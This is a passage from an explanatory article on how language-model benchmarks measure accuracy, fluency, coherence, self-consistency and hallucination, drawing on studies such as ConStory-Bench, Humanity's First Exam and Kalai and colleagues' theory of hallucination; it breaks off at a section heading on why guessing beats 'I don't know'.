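Multiple-choice answers can be graded consistently, while free answers can be misgraded. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally marked some free answers by exact matching, which rejected "the entire limb" because the key was "entire_limb". On nine such questions, models failed both with and without the relevant rule in the prompt in 107 cases. After the researchers converted the questions to fixed options, this happened in 16 cases. But the conversion also let models guess, with a 1.3% to 25% chance of being right, depending on the question.

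Answer matching can handle differences in wording, but a vague answer or several answers at once could fool the grader. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check. Many questions failed their filter because, without the options, it was unclear what kind of answer was expected.

Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it used to be. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large model as the grader. The models wrote longer replies when given options. They often solved the problem first and then went through the list, especially if their own answer wasn't on it.

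The best argument for multiple choice is that it often ranks models in much the same order as written answers do. The six news chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. In the medical study, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two formats. The top four models kept their order, but MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh.

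Other comparisons are less reassuring. Chandak and colleagues found that several open models dropped considerably in the ranking when they had to write their answers, while small chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano moved up. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 depending on the dataset, where 1 means the same order. These results fit Desai and colleagues' finding that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to rank models more similarly.

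Even when models rank in the same order with and without options, the gaps between them can change. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus were 0.2 points apart on the medical questions with options and 5.2 points apart without them. Multiple choice is therefore a reasonable way to separate weak models from strong ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a model will write the right answer.

### The explanation around the answer

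Free-response tests are closer to ordinary use, but they still grade only a small part of what the model writes. In the medical study, the answers in the key averaged 3.4 words, and the judge checked only whether the reply gave the same answer. A correct diagnosis with a false explanation could therefore get full marks, just as Reply A about Jupiter did.

Nananukul and Kejriwal show two replies to an anatomy question, one from a smaller and one from a larger Qwen model. Both explanations are fluent, confident, and the same in length and form. They differ on one anatomical fact, which leads one model to the wrong answer. The error affects the score only because the final answer depended on it.

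Better matching can't solve this, because a short reference answer contains nothing to compare the rest of the explanation with. Chandak and colleagues say their method also doesn't suit tasks such as translation and summarization, and suggest that language models that grade with rubrics may work better for those.

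## How is fluency measured, and does accuracy track it?

Grading only the final answer doesn't distinguish smooth prose from clumsy prose, so researchers measure fluency separately. They test how well a model predicts existing text, compare its output with reference texts, compare large collections of human and machine text, or ask people and model judges for ratings. Only the ratings assess fluency directly, and the other methods are cheaper substitutes for them.

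### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists. For a text of $n$ tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives essentially this definition:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it.

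*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 1/2, then "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or about 4. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

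A model with low perplexity on good prose has learned a lot about what good prose looks like, but the test doesn't have it write any. During the test, the model predicts each next word from the human author's words so far, whereas in ordinary use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes.

The average can also hide factual errors. Suppose one token in a 20-token sentence carries the fact, such as a date. Model P gives the correct date a probability of 0.9 and every other token 0.5. Model Q gives the date only 0.1 but every other token 0.6. Q has the lower perplexity (1.82, compared with 1.94 for P), although it would probably get the date wrong if it wrote the sentence itself. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves mathematically that perplexity can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between models.

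Researchers can also compute the perplexity of text a model generates, using a second model to predict it. This measures how predictable the text is, so a string of clichés can score better than a well-written sentence with an unexpected word in it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI generally. OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures measure how well the models predict code rather than prose.

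In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text and miscellaneous data for 19 open models, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. Perplexity also tracks benchmark scores. Together with the release date, it predicted a capability index based on benchmarks with an R² of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The bigger limitation is that these figures describe a model before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to the proposal, points out that perplexity doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and to be helpful and honest. That stage can change a model a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In Ivanov's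 data, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies because scores vary with the training data and with how a model divides text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Such a model could presumably also write well by avoiding words with that letter.

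### Overlap with reference texts

Both of Desai and colleagues' summarization benchmarks measure overlap with ROUGE-2. One form of ROUGE-2 is the share of adjacent word pairs in the reference that also appear in the output. For example, the reference "Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet" has seven pairs. "No other planet spins as fast as Jupiter" is fluent and true but scores 0%, while "Saturn has the shortest day of any planet" is false but scores 86%. "Jupiter has the shortest day of any any planet" scores 100% despite the repeated word.

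A longer text or several references would make these results less extreme, but the metric would still measure shared wording rather than good writing. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, cite several studies in which such scores correlated poorly with human judgement. They add that systems tuned to these metrics had already saturated the standard data-to-text benchmarks.

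### Comparing collections of text

Another approach compares many machine-written texts with many human-written ones. MAUVE, a measure from 2021, turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates how closely the two collections match. It can detect when a model keeps writing the same few kinds of sentence, which comparing single texts would miss. But it doesn't score individual texts, and models score higher for resembling human writing, including its errors.

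*A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (Imajo, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) scores fluency, truthfulness and helpfulness separately, with a simpler version of this idea. The researchers wrote 50 questions in Japanese from the national school curriculum, such as "What is renewable energy?" Three large Japanese models generated a huge number of answers to each. The researchers filtered out errors, kept 1,000 answers per question, each about 100 characters long, and scored other models' answers against these sets.

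- **Fluency** depends on how often each sequence of one to ten characters in the answer occurs in the reference answers:

$$F = d(L)\sum_{w=1}^{10}\sum_i f(g_i^w)$$

Here $g_i^w$ is the $i$-th sequence of $w$ characters and $f$ is its frequency in the reference set. The discount $d(L)$ is 1 for answers of up to 100 characters and falls steadily to 0 at 150. The researchers then rescale the result.

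- **Truthfulness** is roughly the share of three-character sequences that have a frequency of at least 0.5% in the reference set. The assumption is that rare sequences are probably errors.
- **Helpfulness** is the share of required terms that the answer contains. An answer about superconductivity has to mention temperature, resistance, zero and magnetism.

The average of the three scores had a correlation of 0.99 with GPT-4o's ratings of 50 models' answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Its correlations with two established Japanese benchmarks were lower but still above 0.7.

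This is good evidence that statistics that take little compute can replace a model judge when answers are short and predictable, but weaker evidence for the separate scores. GPT-4o's instructions were to consider correctness and helpfulness, and to deduct points for answers in the wrong language, but they didn't mention fluency. The truthfulness score also measures how familiar the wording is. An answer that reversed cause and effect could still score well by reusing the same short sequences.

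The published scores for 17 models give a rank correlation of 0.72 between fluency and truthfulness. Most of the disagreement comes from two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and without them the two rankings are nearly identical. Gemini matched GPT-4o on truthfulness (both 0.980) but scored only 0.666 for fluency, compared with 0.919. This gap may reflect longer answers rather than worse Japanese, because an answer of 130 characters keeps only 40% of its fluency points, while the truthfulness rule allows the scorer to cut a long answer at the best place. Some of the correlation also comes from the scoring method, since both scores count sequences from the same reference answers.

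### Ratings by people and model judges

Human raters can judge fluency without a reference, and they can mark other faults separately. In an early test of open models, Kasner and Dušek asked three small models and GPT-3.5 to write short texts about structured data, such as a five-day weather outlook, a phone's specifications or the record of an ice hockey match. A hundred crowdworkers then marked errors in the texts.

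| Model | Outputs with any error | Outputs that contradict the data | Outputs with faults of grammar, style, relevance or repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85% | 52% | 8% |
| Mistral | 80% | 53% | 13% |
| Zephyr | 74% | 46% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 37% | 6% |

On average, 80% of the open models' outputs contained an error. GPT-4 checked the same texts and found errors in 91%. The rest of the errors were mostly misleading claims or claims that the data couldn't confirm. The prose was usually fine, and Kasner and Dušek advised other researchers to "forget fluency, solve accuracy."

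The gap is unsurprising, since the patterns of grammar appear in nearly every sentence of a model's training text and many facts appear only rarely. But it means a fluency score would have put all four models near the top even though most of their outputs contained errors.

The human and GPT-4 error counts correlated strongly across kinds of data (0.92) but only moderately across individual outputs (0.52). Humans and GPT-4 each marked about a fifth of the tokens as wrong, but only 6% of all tokens were marked by both. Such ratings are therefore better for comparing averages than for checking a single text.

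Model judges sometimes give high marks to answers in the wrong language, which is partly why Imajo and colleagues chose to work in Japanese. Both models and people can also mistake good style for truth.

### What newer models do

Models have improved a lot since 2024. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) reused Kasner and Dušek's dataset with newer models. They largely assume the output is fluent and focus on factual errors and how much of the data each text covers.

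In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer open models on a related task. Each model received one to nine facts about Czech or Slovak subjects and had to put them into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. The facts were real, altered or fictional. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, gave the results separate ratings from 1 to 5 for faithfulness (agreement with the supplied facts) and fluency. When it rated fluency, it had the names in the data but not the facts.

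The models also had to classify each set of facts as real, altered or fictional. This is an ordinary accuracy test, on which guessing would score about 33%, so we can use the study to compare accuracy directly with both qualities.

| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 54.2% | 4.96 | 3.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.8% | 4.94 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 52.0% | 4.90 | 4.15 |
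| Llama 4 Scout | 48.4% | 4.77 | 4.09 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.3% | 4.84 | 4.13 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37.5% | 4.46 | 3.49 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 36.2% | 4.12 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3% | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Tiny Aya 3.35B | 33.1% | 3.66 | 3.74 |

Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.97 with faithfulness and 0.62 with fluency. It tracks fluency across the whole range of models because the weakest models mostly write less fluently. Among the five most accurate models, though, the correlation with fluency is −0.6. Five models are too few to show that more accurate models write less fluently, but accuracy wouldn't help anyone pick the most fluent model from this group.

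The large models' high faithfulness scores are not directly comparable with the low scores from 2024, because the tasks differ. Weather data in the older test averaged about 3,300 tokens per input, according to Song and colleagues, while the newer test supplied at most nine facts. Kochelka and colleagues found that faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts rose. Faithfulness also measures grounding in the supplied data rather than truth. When given an altered date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct date, 1620, which counted as an error.

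The fluency scores are less certain than the faithfulness scores. Kimi K3's agreement with human annotators was 0.71 for faithfulness but only 0.55 for fluency (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also rated fluency about half a point lower than people did, though the gap varied by language.

### Does fluency still separate the best models?

Strong language models probably differ little in how fluently they write English. The two largest models in Kochelka and colleagues' study averaged about 4.4 out of 5 for English fluency, from a judge that usually scored half a point lower than people did. If that difference applies here, human raters would have put both models close to 5. Neither is among today's strongest models, which presumably write at least as well. When nearly every text gets top marks, a low correlation between fluency and accuracy is weak evidence that the two are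 unrelated.

The evidence for a ceiling is weaker in Japanese. Imajo and colleagues describe some models' fluency as near-perfect, but the best listed model scored 0.949, while the sample answers they wrote by hand scored 1.155. The models had to imitate the style of those answers, so the gap may reflect how well a model copies that style rather than how natural its Japanese is.

Texts that get top marks for grammar can also differ in style. Someone who rates one cover letter at a time could give full marks to a thousand letters that all open with the same sentence. Kasner and Dušek's annotators could mark repetition, but only within a single text. Comparing many outputs, as MAUVE does, reveals formulaic writing, but an ordinary fluency rating doesn't require that comparison.

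Fluency varies much more in languages with little training text. In Upper Sorbian, a relative of Czech and Slovak with about 25,000 speakers, the two largest models scored almost as high on faithfulness as they did in English (4.85 versus 4.97), but their fluency was much lower (3.53 versus about 4.4). Across all nine models, half of the outputs that were faithful but not fluent were in Upper Sorbian.

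Some of that drop may come from the judge, and Kochelka and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences between languages, but this drop is about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The smallest models did far worse, averaging only 1.43 for faithfulness in Upper Sorbian, a score that also penalises writing in the wrong language or copying the data unchanged. Fluency is still a good reason for a reader of Upper Sorbian to choose one model over another, and an English benchmark score is a poor guide to it.

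## Does a model that scores well stay consistent with itself?

A text can be fluent in every sentence and still contradict itself, as Reply C did when it gave Saturn the longer rotation and then called it the faster planet. A text can also be incoherent without contradicting itself, because its sentences don't build on one another. And a model may change its answer when someone repeats or rewords a question, even if each reply makes sense on its own. Researchers test for these faults separately.

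### Scoring whether a text hangs together

One common kind of automatic coherence score assumes that each part of a coherent text makes the next part easier to predict. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) uses a score of this kind. The score is the average log-probability that a separate language model, OPT-2.7B, assigns to the text's tokens given the prompt. This is negative log-perplexity, so a higher coherence score means lower perplexity.

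A text that keeps repeating itself is also very easy to predict, so the study pairs this score with a measure of diversity. It calculates the share of two-token sequences in the text that are distinct, does the same for three-token and four-token sequences, and multiplies the three shares. A text that never repeats a two-token sequence scores 1. Counting words as tokens, "the dog saw the dog saw the dog" has seven two-word sequences, of which three are distinct. The shares are 3/7, 3/6 and 3/5, and the diversity score is about 0.13.

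Garcés Arias compared both measures with human ratings of 250 texts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had continued 50 passages of news and encyclopedia text using each of five methods of picking tokens. Two people had rated each continuation for overall quality on a five-point scale. Both measures can be recalculated after every token, so each text produces a curve. The study measured how closely these curves follow those of 50 human texts and checked whether the closer matches got better ratings.

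| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Coherence curve resembles human ones | 0.15 |
| Diversity curve resembles human ones | 0.54 |
| Diversity of the complete text | 0.51 |
| Q\*Text, a formula combining coherence, diversity and perplexity | 0.61 |

A count of repeated phrases tracked the ratings far better than the coherence curve did. When Garcés Arias scored only the first 64 tokens of each text to remove the effect of length, the coherence curve's correlation with the ratings fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. At 128 tokens it was 0.18.

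The ratings of the five methods are also evidence against using predictability to measure quality. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, got the lowest average rating (2.00). Top-p sampling, which picks at random from the more likely tokens, got the highest (2.69).

These results don't rule out a better automatic measure of coherence. The raters gave one mark for overall quality, so they may have cared more about repetition than coherence, and their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.53. The texts were also poor by current standards. But better ratings wouldn't fix a weakness built into the score. Because it is an average, it can hide a contradiction that depends on a single word, such as "faster" instead of "slower", just as perplexity can hide a wrong date. Garcés Arias accordingly treats predictability as a stand-in for coherence and notes that logical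 consistency goes beyond it.

### Finding contradictions

In 2023, Mündler and colleagues tested for contradictions by having a model write the same sentence of a text twice from the same context, then asking a language model whether the two versions conflicted. This can reveal facts the model is unsure of, but a reader normally sees only one version. Newer benchmarks look for contradictions within one long text.

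Comparing every pair of sentences isn't practical. A story of 600 sentences has about 180,000 pairs, and most of them have nothing to do with each other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, therefore narrow the search first. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a plot idea, and others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. A model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then checks each story in four steps:

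1. It scans the story for passages that might conflict, using a separate prompt for each of five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narrative style.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes the evidence, explains the conflict and assigns one of 19 error types, such as a character forgetting a skill.
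4. It records all this in a standard format with the exact position of each quotation, so that a person can check the verdict.

In one story, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson, but his identity card says Robert Wilson. That looks like a mistake, though in a thriller it could be deliberate. In another published example, John goes to the cinema "yesterday" and the next morning tells his colleagues about "last night's movie", which is hard to read as a contradiction. The method can also miss real contradictions. If Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carla, and Carla is older than Anna, no two of the statements conflict, but the three together do.

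Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the benchmark reports contradictions per 10,000 words:

$$\text{error density} = \frac{\text{contradictions found}}{\text{words}/10{,}000}$$

These are the results for some of the models, all from 2024 or 2025:

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Average length (words) | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
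| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.56 | 5,424 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4 | 0.67 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Its contradiction density was about a sixth of GPT-4o's, so consistency improved a great deal along with capability between these two OpenAI models. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve consistency, since the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did no better than the one with 32 billion, though the two also differ in training.

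Density isn't entirely fair either, because the first page of a story has very little before it to contradict. A model that stops after 1,200 words, when the prompt asked for at least 8,000, never reaches the hard part. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each prompt by

$$Q = \frac{\text{words}}{1 + \text{contradictions}}$$

This formula rewards length so heavily that a 9,000-word story with one contradiction scores 4,500, more than a flawless story of 4,000 words. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5 moves ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average rank of 4.9 compared with 7.8, even though Claude's contradiction density is higher. Which model is more consistent depends on whether the reader cares more about length or about avoiding contradictions.

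Most of the contradictions concerned factual details or the timeline. They tended to appear around the middle of a story, and stories written from only a plot idea usually had more of them. Li and colleagues also examined two small Qwen models and found that errors tended to occur where the model was less certain about the next token. They measured this uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

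where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th candidate token. Entropy is 1 when two tokens are equally likely and 2 when four are. The link makes sense, since a model that has lost track of a character's eye colour will spread its probability over several colours. High entropy isn't proof of an error, though, because a story can also continue in many equally good ways.

### What happens as texts get longer

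In ConStory-Bench, the number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to the length of the story. The correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). One might expect contradictions to grow faster than length, because doubling the length of a story roughly quadruples the number of pairs of passages that could conflict. Perhaps most passages are too unrelated to conflict, or perhaps the judge misses more contradictions in longer stories.

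The judge does miss more contradictions in very long stories. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a model judge read stories of up to 100,000 words from an early version of their writing software. The density of contradictions it reported fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and again between 50,000 and 100,000. Wan and Chen conclude that the judge can't list every contradiction in so much text, rather than that the longest stories are almost three times as consistent as the shortest.

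They solve this by putting a marker about 10,000 words before the end of the story. The judge still reads the whole story, but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. So however long the story is, the judge looks for errors in a stretch of about the same length and checks that stretch against everything before it.

They then compared several ways of getting the same model to write a story of about 10,000 words. The simplest is to ask for the whole story at once. The others write chapter by chapter from an outline or plan and differ in what information they keep from earlier chapters. One keeps a summary that the model rewrites after each chapter. DOME, an earlier system, stores facts in a knowledge graph, a database of how people and things are related. Wan and Chen's own system, NSTAgent, keeps a structured list of past events, unresolved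 plot threads and each character's current state, and lets the model search earlier chapters.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: contradictions per 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: writing quality | GPT-5.6 Luna: contradictions per 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna: writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 9.3 | 8.71 | 8.0 | 9.23 |
| Rewritten summary | 9.2 | 8.95 | 6.7 | 9.23 |
| DOME | 16.8 | 4.87 | 11.4 | 6.95 |
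| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 9.00 | 6.8 | 9.26 |

These densities are many times higher than those in ConStory-Bench, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because Wan and Chen count differently and changed the judge's instructions. Neither set is a firm estimate of how many contradictions a careful reader would find. Comparisons within the table are safer.

Each column compares results from the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has one score on any given exam, but its stories contained 2.6 times as many contradictions with DOME as with NSTAgent. So even if exam scores correlated perfectly with consistency, they would leave out much of what determines whether a particular product writes consistent text. Wan and Chen also report that NSTAgent's consistency doesn't get noticeably worse between 10,000 and 100,000 words.

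The quality scores are much less sensitive to contradictions. Writing from a summary instead of all at once reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's contradictions by 16%, but its quality score stayed at 9.23.

All of this evidence comes from fiction, where the model makes up the facts and then has to stay consistent with them. In a factual report, a model can often get the same date right twice because it learned the date in training, so the rates may not apply there.

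### Asking again

A model can write texts that are each consistent and still answer the same question differently each time. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this, because it averages over attempts. A model that scores 75% might always answer three quarters of the questions correctly and never the rest, or it might have a 75% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. A user who relies on the model for the same task every day would much prefer the first, at least once they know which tasks it can do.

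*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed around this difference. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. In one prompt, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them.

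Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family on the main score only if all 16 answers are right, from four attempts at each of the four prompts. The researchers sampled each prompt six times. A single mistake greatly reduces the chance of credit, because if five of the six answers to a prompt are right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error.

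Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8% and varied more, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore failed more than twice as many families as GPT-6.2 Astra, although their single-try scores were nearly equal. The lowest family score among all 18 models was 18.6%.

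### How the errors cluster

A fall from 97% to 86% may look alarming, but it is smaller than chance alone would produce. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right with probability

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

To reach 85.8% with independent errors, a model would need to be right 99.0% of the time on each answer. The errors must therefore cluster on certain prompts or families. Here is how four imaginary models would do, each with a single-try accuracy of 97%:

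| Where the errors fall | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Every answer has a 3% chance of being wrong | 61% |
| In 15% of families, every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong; the rest never fail | 85% |
| 3% of prompts always fail, no two of them in the same family | 88% |
| 3% of families always fail | 97% |

The real results are close to the two middle rows but don't fit the last row, because each of the top five models solved every family at least once. Telling which middle row is right would require the results for each prompt. The difference matters to users because asking again gives another wrong answer if a prompt always fails, but if it fails a fifth of the time, the answers will sometimes disagree and the user can tell that something is wrong.

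Clustered errors help someone who repeats the same task, but not someone with many different tasks. A model with 97% accuracy has about a 61% chance of correctly answering 16 unrelated questions, picked at random and asked once each, however its errors cluster. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates can add up in this way until a model fails most tasks with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, a model fails most tasks of 23 or more steps.

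### How far the exam reaches

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam doesn't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions in general. The leading models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions. The selection may also have affected the ranking. OpenAI's models had the two highest single-try scores, but four of the five earlier models came from Google and Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the questions may target the weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models more closely.

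According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models, even though an original question was kept only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. That score can't show that the models are less reliable than people, because the comparison would require a human score for 16 answers in a row.

The exam also tests little prose writing. By Rojas's count, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. A model that miscounts objects in a photograph may still be very consistent when it writes. The part of the exam closest to writing is a group of 13 families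 that test whether models follow instructions on what to leave out or how to format a reply.

For some uses, even a perfect score on an exam of this size would be too little evidence. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues warn that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between a model that is right 99.9% of the time, failing once in 1,000 attempts, and one that is right 99.999% of the time, failing once in 100,000. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. It therefore takes about 3,000 flawless attempts to establish 99.9% reliability and about 300,000 to establish 99.999%, so Kim and colleagues look for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer attempts. The exam here has only 3,264 answers, six to each of 544 prompts, and answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

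Finally, the family score combines consistency with correctness. A model that always counts five mugs when there are four is perfectly consistent and gets no credit. To measure consistency alone, researchers would have to compare a model's answers with each other and ignore the answer key. For a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that two independent attempts agree is

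$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a model has probability $p$ of answering a yes/no question correctly, two independently sampled answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is 94% when $p$ is either 0.97 or 0.03, so agreement alone doesn't show whether the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong about the question.

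## Why does scoring by accuracy reward confident guessing?

When a model would answer a question differently each time, "I don't know" is often the better reply. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

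The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, developed their explanation further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They argue that the first stage of training makes a model likely to invent details, and that accuracy scores then discourage developers from fixing this, because a model scores higher by guessing than by declining to answer.

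### How training on true text produces false details

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by minimising the loss, or log-perplexity. Kalai and colleagues show that this can produce falsehoods even if every training text is true. Their proof compares generating text with distinguishing valid texts from errors.

Divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Now build a test in which half the examples come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise labels it an error. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of examples it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model writes an error itself.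 Theorem 1 is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

When the last two terms are small, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate on the test. The term $\delta$ measures calibration by comparing the share of the model's output above the threshold with the share of the training distribution above it.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output, so its share of the output is more than twice its share of the test. Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are the valid ones. If $\delta$ is small, texts below the threshold are about as common in the model's output as in the training distribution. But the model gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones can make up at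 most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

Suppose, for example, that the training data don't include a certain person's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model labels them all errors. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$, and $\delta = 0$ because nothing lies above the threshold. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. This bound is almost exact, since a model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

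A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large, because that reply would be far more common in its output than in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, the model can reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down together.

A second result estimates how common such errors should be for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Let $sr$ be the singleton rate, the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

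$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday examples are singletons, a calibrated model trained on a billion such examples must get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. With only 100,000 examples, the third term is larger than 20% and the formula guarantees nothing.

Facts that appear only once matter because, as Alan Turing realized, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the data. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that a model's guesses about missing facts can't depend on the right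 answers, so one can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training.

We should expect a pretrained model to write fluent text with false details. Unlike grammar, a birth date that appears in only one obituary follows no rule, so the model may write a grammatical sentence about someone's birth and get the day wrong.

The singleton rate doesn't explain every falsehood. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads text as tokens rather than letters. Models also invent references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

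### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

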